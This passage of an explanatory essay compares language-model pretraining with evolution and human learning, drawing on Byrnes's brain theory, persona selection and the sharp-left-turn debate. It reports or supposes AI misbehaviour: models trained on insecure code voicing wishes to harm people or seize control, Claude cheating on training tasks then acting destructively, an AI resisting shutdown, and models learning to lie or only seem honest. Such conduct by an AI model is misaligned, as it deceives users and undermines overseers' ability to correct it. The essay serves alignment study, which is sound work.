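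Another part of Pope's account applies more directly to pretraining. He thinks people's values affect which plans occur to them, as well as how they choose between plans. Someone trying to get their mother out of a burning building will imagine firefighters carrying her to safety. They won't usually imagine an explosion throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out. A model that learns to predict human writing could pick up a similar tendency to come up with ordinary, humane plans, although it also has to predict the plans of swindlers.

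Developers could make pretraining more like learning within a human lifetime by adding something like reward throughout. Pope described on the AXRP podcast a method that labels pretraining text by whether it shows good or bad behaviour. The model learns to write differently after each label, and a developer can supply the good label whenever people use the model. Pope compares the labels to inborn controls that let simple circuits steer what a brain has learned. The model still learns to produce both kinds of behaviour, so the method lets developers switch between dispositions more than it fixes a single one.

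## The view that evolution mainly supplied reward functions

Pope and Turner think genes set up a learning brain, give it some fairly simple rewards and leave the rest to experience. Steven Byrnes agrees that the brain learns from experience, but he thinks evolution built a much more elaborate set of signals to guide that learning, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, has argued for Byrnes's theory in an essay for Asterisk and in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

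Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected the objectives they train networks on, preferring mathematically simple ones such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution produced many objectives, which apply to different parts of the brain and become active at different ages. If so, evolution's closest counterpart in AI is the person who writes the reward function.

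### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes's post *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into parts that must learn before they are useful and parts that need not. The first group, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. He thinks it begins like a neural network with random weights, and that its early output helps the animal no more than random output would. As in Turner's account, genes still set its architecture and learning settings.

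The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Its circuits are mostly hardwired and work from birth. On this account, they let a newborn zebra run before its cortex has learned much. Byrnes therefore rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining", which suggests that evolution gives the cortex useful starting weights. If Byrnes is right, Karpathy's comparison would fail for most of the brain, although Karpathy is right that the zebra inherits a skill.

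In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's software that holds its specific rules, such as which tax form to attach for which state. One of the steering subsystem's rules is to grow goosebumps when cold. Another responds to hunger by cutting back on growth and fertility and rewarding the cortex for finding food. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run, so they don't have to learn this by trial and error, which might kill them on the first attempt.

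Other rules produce training signals. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a person's run roughly similar algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's rewards high social status. He calls this example oversimplified. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on its reward and what it observes.

The steering subsystem also needs its own crude sensory processing. For the reason Turner gave, a mouse's genes can't connect the escape circuit to whatever its visual cortex learns about birds. But they can build a detector in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem, that responds to expanding dark blobs, and wire it to the escape circuit.

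### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone used the example of a spider to explain to Patel how, in Byrnes's view, an inborn reaction could come to respond to a learned concept.

Suppose something small and dark scuttles towards a person. The superior colliculus detects it and the person flinches, without having learned to. The flinch also brings a negative reward, so the person will tend to avoid whatever led to it. But this reward depends on a crude detector that responds to scuttling things, whether or not they are spiders.

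Meanwhile, another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. Its inputs come from the person's learned model of the world, which by now includes a concept of spiders. The neurons that produce the flinch are in a place that genes can specify, so genes can connect them to the predictor as its training signal. Byrnes describes this kind of circuit in *The short-term predictor*. A simple version could work like this:

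p(t) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(t)

Δwᵢ = η [s(t + δ) − p(t)] xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ is the activity of one learned feature, wᵢ is the strength of its connection and p is the prediction. The signal s is 1 if a flinch follows after a short delay δ, and 0 otherwise. With η at 0.5 and all the weights starting at zero, the weight of the connection from "spider" rises to 0.5 after the first flinch, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. A feature such as "in the kitchen", which is usually active without any flinch, ends up with little weight.

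Now suppose someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus has nothing to detect, but the word activates the concept, the predictor's output rises to 0.875, and the person shudders. Patel objected that nobody had ever trained the brain on that sentence. Marblestone replied that the predictor doesn't need such training, because its inputs are already abstract. Anything that activates the concept can trigger the predictor, including a book about spiders.

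The equations are incomplete. If people often talked about spiders without flinching, the connection would weaken, unless learning also let other inputs cancel it during harmless conversation. Byrnes's fuller theory adds circuitry. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, he puts the predictor in a closed loop so it can predict events much further ahead, such as a meal in the next ten minutes.

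People can inherit a tendency to fear spiders even if Turner is right that genes can't wire up a concept directly. The flinch is innate, and people learn which concepts predict it. Genes therefore have only loose control over what people fear, since people can learn to flinch at anything that reliably comes before a flinch. Byrnes notes that if he kept bumping his head in a particular cave, he would learn to flinch there, although none of his ancestors had ever seen the cave.

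### Social desires and the patient who couldn't decide

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, raised the same problem about social desires in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He found it easy to see how evolution made people want food that smells good, because genes can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons. But no sensor detects social standing. The brain has to work it out from many pieces of information, yet people reliably care about it. Sutskever said he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution produced this desire.

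Like Turner, he doubted that genes could rely on a concept's usual location in the brain, because some people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions, crowded into the remaining half.

Marblestone thinks Byrnes has answered Sutskever. His example is the embarrassment he would feel if he misdescribed the ideas of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and LeCun heard about it. Evolution could not prepare him for LeCun or podcasts, but it could give him rough detectors for faces, friendliness and threat, along with an inborn shame response. Predictors of those reactions, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn which people and situations matter. A thought about LeCun can then produce shame, which can train later behaviour.

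Laughter is a more developed example. According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, Byrnes thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A child's predictor could respond at first to tickling and peekaboo, and later to awkward remarks and jokes.

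Status is harder, because nobody has shown which crude signals would be enough to train a predictor of it. But simple detectors can build on one another. Marblestone cites a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which starts with a detector for one object making another move. The model labels the likely cause as a hand. Because people tend to look towards hands, it can then use the hands it has labeled to learn where a person is looking. This shows that the method can work for one social skill, though learning to want someone's respect is very different from learning where they are looking.

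Sutskever also described a man he had read about, whose stroke or accident had destroyed his ability to process emotion. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that something went wrong. Byrnes's theory includes something similar, a Thought Assessor that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. Without such predictions, a person might understand every option and still have little reason to prefer one.

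The case is weaker as evidence than it sounds. Sutskever described it from memory. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary on the interview, questions whether the man had lost all emotion and whether the damage had spared the rest of his thinking. Even if both are true, the case shows only that an adult human brain depends on emotion to make decisions, and a model trained differently may not.

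### How far the evidence goes

Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is the number of cell types in different parts of the brain. A learning area can consist of many copies of a few kinds of neuron, since experience will shape their connections. In a hardwired circuit, particular neurons have to connect to each other without learning, probably through distinctive molecules on their surfaces. The steering subsystem should therefore have more cell types.

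Two atlases of the mouse brain broadly support this. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei by which genes were active in them and found 4,998 clusters. Cell types were most diverse in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the brainstem. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 clusters, with the most in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. They sampled far more cells from the cortex and related areas, so heavier sampling can't explain the difference. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* found that the two atlases' cluster counts agree closely from region to region, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

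But the details fit Byrnes's division less neatly. Yao and colleagues found that the many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more than the types in the cortex do. A single cortical area also contains more clusters than many of the small structures in those lower regions, whose totals are high partly because they contain so many structures. The atlas also shows that neurons in the hypothalamus are closely related to those in part of the amygdala, although Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem.

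Cell types are only indirect evidence about rewards. The brainstem also controls breathing, heart rate and balance, and these functions could account for much of the variety. Marblestone told Patel that researchers don't yet know how all these cells connect or what their circuits do. The cell-type counts would fit almost any theory in which the lower brain has many specialized functions.

Marblestone's Asterisk essay also describes findings that bear more directly on rewards. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a fly's brain seems to use many training signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the song the bird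 remembers from its tutor, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal.

None of this tests whether a human brain learns to fear the word "spider" the way Byrnes proposes. Marblestone himself called the theory "very speculative" in the interview and "far from validated in its details" in the essay.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is also disputed. In its favor, Byrnes argues that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure but does very different jobs, such as vision and language, which makes sense if one learning algorithm receives different data. He says his confidence comes mostly from how much the theory has helped him explain, which is hard for others to check. He expects many evolutionary psychologists, including Pinker, to disagree, because they think evolution built specialized knowledge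 into the cortex.

A reader of *The short-term predictor* doubted that a brainstem could guide a newborn opossum, after less than two weeks of gestation, into its mother's pouch and onto a teat. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex reportedly suckle normally, and that following a smell might be enough to find the teat. He admitted that the rat evidence wasn't decisive, since those rats still had other learning areas. The reader also suggested that genes might set a few of a predictor's starting weights. Byrnes doubts this, but thinks his theory would need little change if it were true.

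### Simulations of evolved rewards

Computer simulations can show whether evolving a reward function is a workable strategy in the first place. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman built a grid world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each simulated animal inherited two neural networks. One judged how good the animal's situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learned from changes in the first network's judgement:

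reward(t) = E(situation at t) − E(situation at t − 1)

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, each animal inherited a way of judging how good its situation was. When a move led to a situation the animal judged better, it became more likely to repeat that move. Ackley and Littman didn't specify what the animals should value. Animals that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and inherited judgements that led to useful learning became more common. Populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. However, when the researchers ran one successful population for far longer, it eventually died out.

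Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked what the best reward would look like in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They defined it as:

r* = argmax over r of E[ F(life of an agent that learns from r) ]

F measures fitness, and E averages over many environments and lifetimes. In the meta-learning described earlier, the outer optimizer searched for good starting weights, but here it searches for a reward function and the agent has to learn everything else.

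In one experiment, fitness depended on how often an agent ate, and its food came in boxes that it had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best rewards encouraged agents to open boxes anyway, so they already had the skill when the food arrived. In another experiment, fitness again depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The best rewards took account of both thirst and hunger. In both cases, a reward that simply copied fitness did worse.

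This supports Marblestone's point that an animal can't learn much directly from survival and reproduction, because those signals come too late. An animal learns better if evolution has given it rewards for play, exploration and other things that help it later. But the researchers had designed agents that learn from rewards, so their results can't show that brains evolved this way. They also used tiny worlds, where a computer could test a great many rewards.

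### What a developer would have to supply

If Byrnes is right, pretraining resembles only part of what a brain does during life. As Pope said, brains and language models both learn by prediction, but the model has no hypothalamus producing hunger, shame or affection while it learns. The closest counterpart is the reward that developers add in post-training. A developer who wants an honest model would then have to design something that shapes its honesty the way inborn reactions shape human social behaviour.

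Most rewards in current training are much cruder than that, often just one score for a whole solution. Developers sometimes use something closer to a Thought Assessor. They collect human ratings of a model's answers and train a second network, usually itself pretrained, to predict them. The ratings correspond to the flinch, and the network's learned concepts let it score answers that nobody has rated. It also has the same weakness as the predictor in the spider example. If raters prefer answers that merely sound honest, the network will learn to reward those.

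Byrnes thinks intelligence can develop without human social drives. In *Two subsystems* he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. He bases this description partly on people he has known. He therefore expects brain-like AI to have inhuman motives unless its developers learn how the human drives work and build them in.

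This advice may not apply to language models. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from systems that learn continually and plan with a model of the world, and he doesn't expect language models to reach it. Marblestone accepts in Asterisk that if large language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's theory is of little use for AI safety.

Language models also learn from text written by people with hypothalamuses, a source of human-like behaviour that a newborn's cortex lacks. To predict how a frightened person acts, or how someone apologizes after an embarrassing mistake, a model has to learn how fear and shame affect behaviour. Imitation could therefore reproduce many of the effects of human drives without the drives themselves. When Patel asked whether pretraining might already supply something like the value function that the brain-damaged man had lost, Sutskever said it could, but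 that this was "not 100% obvious".

Even a good imitation of a drive would hold up differently from a real one under later training. A person who gets away with a lie may still feel ashamed, and the shame punishes the lie and makes the next one less likely. A model can write convincingly about shame, but writing about it doesn't change the model's weights. If post-training rewards a successful lie, nothing counteracts that unless developers have included a penalty for lying in the reward.

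## The view that pretraining has no counterpart in biology

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training." Patel offered him the two usual comparisons, the first 13 to 18 years of a person's life and some three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw similarities to both and said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both of these", but he thought the differences were large.

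Pretraining differs from childhood partly in the amount of data. A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows much less, but in Sutskever's view knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. Patel suggested that pretraining is another 10,000 hours of practice, which developers don't have to arrange separately because the text already contains it.

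Sutskever thought evolution might have an edge over pretraining because it built in emotions that text may not supply. He also found pretraining itself hard to reason about. When a model makes a mistake, the cause may be that the training text happened to contain too little support for the right answer, which is hard to check.

### Old skills and recent ones

Sutskever suggested a way to tell whether people learn quickly because of what they inherit. Evolution may have given us a strong prior for skills that mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But if people also learn quickly and reliably in a field that hardly existed until recently, inherited knowledge of that field can't be the reason.

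Driving illustrates the test. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and evolution may explain much of that speed by having given people good vision. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and had seen little variety. The same could be true of movement. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but he thought they were still far from learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does.

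Mathematics and programming are different, because our ancestors didn't need them. Since people still learn both well, Sutskever concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He included language with less confidence. It is his weakest example, because people have been talking for far longer than they have been doing algebra.

The test concerns how fast someone learns, not how skilled they become. Sutskever agreed that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, so their later progress in those fields doesn't count against his view. A proper comparison would count the examples a person and a model each need to learn something new to both, but he gave no such figures.

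Even with good figures, the test would leave much unresolved. A student who takes up programming at 18 has already spent 18 years learning other things, so the fair comparison is with a pretrained model learning something new rather than a network starting from random weights. The student may also be reusing older abilities, as readers use a visual system that evolved for other purposes. Sutskever himself mentioned that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from the hardware.

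The test separates inherited knowledge of a subject from a better general method of learning, but evolution could supply both. If people learn mathematics with an inherited general method, this supports Patel's view that evolution mainly provides a learning algorithm. Pretraining would then make up for a weaker method by using an enormous amount of text, which neither evolution nor a childhood does.

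### Amodei's place in between

Amodei starts from the same puzzle about data. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), he told Patel that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A model's weights start out random, so pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gave us and some of what we learn for ourselves.

He described human adaptation as a hierarchy that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He placed a language model's stages of learning between these levels. Pretraining and reinforcement learning fall between evolution and learning on the spot, and in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning.

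Amodei treats pretraining and reinforcement learning alike because he thinks both generalize once the training is broad enough. He recalls that OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on a fairly small collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalize. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

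Patel asked what the comparison explained. He argued that if slow, data-hungry training is acceptable because it resembles evolution, and if it produces a model that learns quickly in context, developers shouldn't need to build special environments to teach the model to use Slack. Amodei replied that developers build these environments to give the model enough variety to generalize, not to cover every skill. This is a reasonable account of what developers are doing, but it would be just as reasonable if pretraining were purely like evolution or purely like schooling.

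The claim that pretraining falls between evolution and lifetime learning is testable only if it specifies a measure. Amodei's hierarchy can be tested on the amount of data needed. It would count against the hierarchy if a network that started from random weights learned grammar from as few words as a child hears, or if a model needed as much text to pick up a pattern in its prompt as it had needed in pretraining. On other measures, pretraining isn't in between. It changes the network directly, as lifetime learning does, and unlike both evolution and lifetime learning, it gives the model no way to act on its surroundings.

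For dispositions, the hierarchy fits almost any result. A lasting tendency to seek power after pretraining could be attributed to the evolutionary side of the process, and its removal by a few rewards could be attributed to the learning side. The hierarchy therefore doesn't help a developer who wants an honest model decide whether to work on the text or the rewards. Amodei was mainly trying to explain why models need so much data, and he said he didn't know the full answer, so it would be unfair to treat the hierarchy as a failed theory of values. He has a separate, more specific account of where a model's motives come from, which depends on what the pretraining text contains.

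### Copies of evolved creatures

Karpathy told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that he is wary of comparing models with animals, even though he called pretraining "crappy evolution". He is wary because developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, rather than evolving them. He calls the results "ghosts or spirits", and his essay on animals and ghosts describes them as imperfect replicas, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

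A letter apologizing to a friend for missing a wedding has several causes. Evolution gave the writer a fear of losing friends, her family taught her when to feel guilty, and her culture supplied the form of the apology. A model that learns to predict such letters can acquire a humanlike motive, meaning a tendency to act as a person with that motive would, even though none of these causes acted on the model.

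In this explanation, evolution influences the model only indirectly, by helping to shape the people who wrote the text. What the model learns depends on what they wrote down. Text may underrepresent the motives people hide and overrepresent those that make good stories. It also includes fictional characters, such as the murderous computers of science fiction.

Karpathy thinks the method of training has no real parallel in animals either. Pretraining pushes the network towards the correct output at every step. An animal may watch another animal do something, but nobody controls its muscles while it learns. The closest case he could think of was a parent moving a child's hand to show how to use a spoon, and he doubted that the child's brain learns from the movement in the same way.

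Biology does have imitation. Children pick up ambitions, manners and prejudices from the people around them, and some of these have as little basis in their genes as a model's dispositions have in its architecture. But a child's own drives affect which examples she follows, while a newly pretrained model can continue a coward's story as readily as a hero's. Karpathy therefore calls it a "shape shifter", with later training added on top.

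### Selecting a character

If a pretrained model can imitate so many people, something must determine which of them it acts like. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining. He described a common belief that post-training selects one or more of these personas more than it creates a new goal. In a footnote, he called the broader idea behind this belief a hypothesis that Anthropic's researchers were still developing ways to test.

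Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave the fullest version a month later. All three work at Anthropic, and they say the idea is older. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A pretrained model continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference. To predict such a passage well, a model has to represent what David wants and knows. A conversation with an AI assistant is another document with characters, one of whom is the Assistant. On this account, post-training refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is.

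In its strictest form, the idea is an application of Bayes' rule. Each training example consists of an input x and a response y, and it counts as evidence about the sort of character who would respond in that way:

p(character | training) ∝ p(character) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out treating an honest programmer as 99 times more likely than a malicious one. A malicious programmer puts a security flaw in half of their programs, and an honest one in 1 of every 100. Each flawed program in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two of them, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favor of malice. But if the user has asked for a flawed program, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would supply one, so the odds don't change.

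Experiments have produced much the same pattern. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code no longer had this broad effect when the requests asked for insecure code. One could explain the first result without characters, for example by supposing that training strengthened a general tendency towards harmful output. The second result is harder to explain that way, because the code was just as insecure.

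Amodei reports a similar case from Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its tasks but left it ways to do so. After cheating, it began behaving destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The problem went away when the researchers instead invited Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

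Plain statements about a character can also change a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This is the expected result if the model stores facts about characters and uses them when it plays one.

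Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. Marks and colleagues report that researchers found such patterns for evil, flattery and making things up. A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found a feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour caused by narrow training and was also active on pretraining passages that quoted morally dubious characters. Another group found a direction of activity that tracks how much a model is behaving as an assistant. This direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

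The everyday behaviour of assistants is weaker evidence, because some of their resemblance to people may be deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter piece for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. But no developer is likely to have trained Claude to tell a customer, as it once did, that it would deliver a purchase in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

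### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it runs. At the other, the model has aims of its own and the Assistant is only a mask. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction.

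One of their own experiments counts against the view that the model is a pure simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. A user was tossing the coin to decide between a task Claude favours (a probability problem) and one it avoids (planning to poison a city's water). The model continued with "heads", which led to the favoured task, 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the passage, the pretrained model behind it usually gave the two outcomes about even odds. The words belonged to the user, so a pure simulator should have had no reason to favour either result. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the rest of the text, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

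Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Marks and colleagues point out that tools that look for familiar human concepts may miss unfamiliar ones. The true share could therefore be larger.

Marks and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that reuse is easier than invention. They compare it to the forelimbs of vertebrates, which evolution adapted into wings, flippers and hands. A pretrained network can already represent many goal-directed characters, so adapting one of them should be the simplest way to fit the post-training examples. But networks that began with random weights have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level with no human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character. More post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn such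 behaviour. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could.

Persona selection gives developers practical guidance, unlike the claim that pretraining lies somewhere in between. Suppose an assistant has to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to claim that it has no instructions would be evidence that the Assistant is a liar, and could make it less honest elsewhere. Developers can avoid this by training it to say that it can't discuss them. They can also add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, an approach researchers have begun to test. *A Case for Model Persona Research* allows that human examples may be a poor guide if the traits that matter are specific to AI.

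However, an honest character may not be enough to make a system honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would still deceive the user, even though Bob would be telling the truth.

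## What each view predicts about misaligned models

Evolution most often comes up in AI safety as part of an argument about contraception:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they left in later generations.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex, good food and friendship, and many now use contraception to have sex without having children.
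3. Training a neural network resembles evolution in the ways that matter here.
4. So training a system for a goal need not produce a system that wants that goal.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues compared training to evolution and suggested that a decision not to have children might be an example of human aims departing from genetic fitness.

They also described an AI that learns to find the door in a maze. In training, every door happens to be red, so two different objectives give the same score:

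O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

If the developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may skilfully find its way to a red object. Its ability to navigate has carried over to the new maze, but it has the wrong goal. This example doesn't depend on evolution, so the conclusion could be true even if premise 3 is false.

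### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much stronger claim in 2022. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point generalize far beyond its training, and that its alignment will fail to generalize with them. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can, but they didn't start eating and mating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

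Soares thinks abilities generalize better than goals because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pushes an AI's goals towards what its developers want. A team might train an AI to accept being shut down in many different games and conclude that the problem is solved. Once the AI is capable enough, it may see that it can't achieve its goals if someone switches it off, and start to resist. Soares doesn't find it reassuring that current models answer moral questions well, since he would expect that either way. He acknowledges that this makes his view hard to test before it is too late.

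He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, the comparison with natural selection is their main argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail.

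In an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ greatly, but they think this makes matters worse. A genome is small, so evolution had to find compact solutions. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and genes for being a real friend were simpler than genes for faking it in every situation. Gradient descent can store far more patterns of conversation, so it relies less on that shortcut. A model can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and it could likewise learn to sound honest without becoming honest.

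This directly challenges the hope that a model will acquire good motives by imitating good people. But it relies on a particular account of how human honesty evolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still exploring guesses about such traits.

### Pope's reply

Pope thinks human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Through culture, humans began to keep some of the learning that most other animals lose when they die. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. With his estimate of 1.2 billion brain updates per generation, that still gives:

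1.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁵

If a brain update adds as much information as a generation of selection, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, but the share of their learning that passed to later generations rose suddenly.

AI developers have no similar pool of wasted computing to draw on, because they already put most of their computing into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. They do start each new model from scratch, but each generation uses so much more computing than the last that carrying over the earlier training would make a fairly small difference.

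To repeat what happened in human evolution, Pope writes, a developer would have to do three things:

- create an inner learner whose objective makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has
- let it run without any supervision from the outer process.

The last condition matters most for values. Evolution doesn't correct a brain when it starts to learn something that will reduce its owner's fitness. It couldn't select against a taste for ice cream, for example, because our ancestors had no ice cream. A summary of Pope's *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* contrasts this with AI training, where researchers can penalize a model for behaviour they don't want.

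Pope also disputes what contraception shows. Soares treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. But a person born today has never lived in the ancestral environment, and her brain has been learning from modern life since birth. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. Their different behavior is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how a single trained model will behave in a new environment.

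He concludes that if we understand why human abilities jumped, and the cause is absent from AI development, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI at all. As an analogy, he imagines a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Carmakers that don't use landmines can learn almost nothing from those explosions.

Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. AI could speed up AI research, or models could seek out new training data for themselves. He considers the second riskier, because repeated training on models' own output could lead them away from human values.

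We may not understand the human case as well as Pope's conclusion requires. Other animals also learn from their parents, and language, fire or better cooperation may have mattered as much as how much knowledge each generation passed on.

### Mowshowitz's response and Pope's answer

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (October 2023), Mowshowitz wrote that he thought Pope's three conditions were much too strict. An inner optimizer could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and it would only have to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not billions of times more powerful. Supervision could also exist but be too weak. For example, fitness limits culture somewhat, since celibate religious groups have tended to stay small, but it hasn't kept modern culture aligned with reproduction.

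Pope allowed that progress could be fast if AIs improve other AIs or produce data to train them. Mowshowitz also saw a close parallel between this and humans teaching their children, which Pope had said caused the human jump. He thought the success of present alignment techniques was only weak evidence, because the worry is that they will fail when models become more capable.

His broadest objection was that human history should make us less optimistic about AI, because we would surely be more optimistic if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness.

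Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread him, and that the three conditions describe only a sharp left turn with the same causes as the human one, not every way AI could go wrong. He used Bayes' rule to discuss the evidence. Let H be the human sharp left turn, and let G be the claim that general features of optimization cause such turns. On Pope's reading, Soares thinks H would have been very unlikely if G were false. Pope thinks the peculiarities of evolution would have produced H anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose G starts with a 20 per cent probability and H is certain if G is true. Observing H then raises the probability of G to about 71 per cent if H had only a 10 per cent chance without G, but leaves it at 20 per cent if H was certain either way.

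Pope considered Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible. Mowshowitz is right that if one outcome would have lowered the probability of G, the other must raise it, but the rise can be tiny. If the alternative history had a 1 per cent chance, ruling it out could raise a 20 per cent estimate for G to at most 20.2 per cent. The disagreement therefore depends on how well evolution's peculiarities explain the human case, which neither can settle by logic alone.

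Byrnes reviewed the dispute in January 2025, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and traced part of it to different assumptions about how autonomous AI will be and how closely people will supervise it. He was mostly pessimistic. Developers can inspect and correct a model during training, which supports Pope's view, but an AI that kept learning by itself after its release would be much harder to correct.

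### Did evolution fail?

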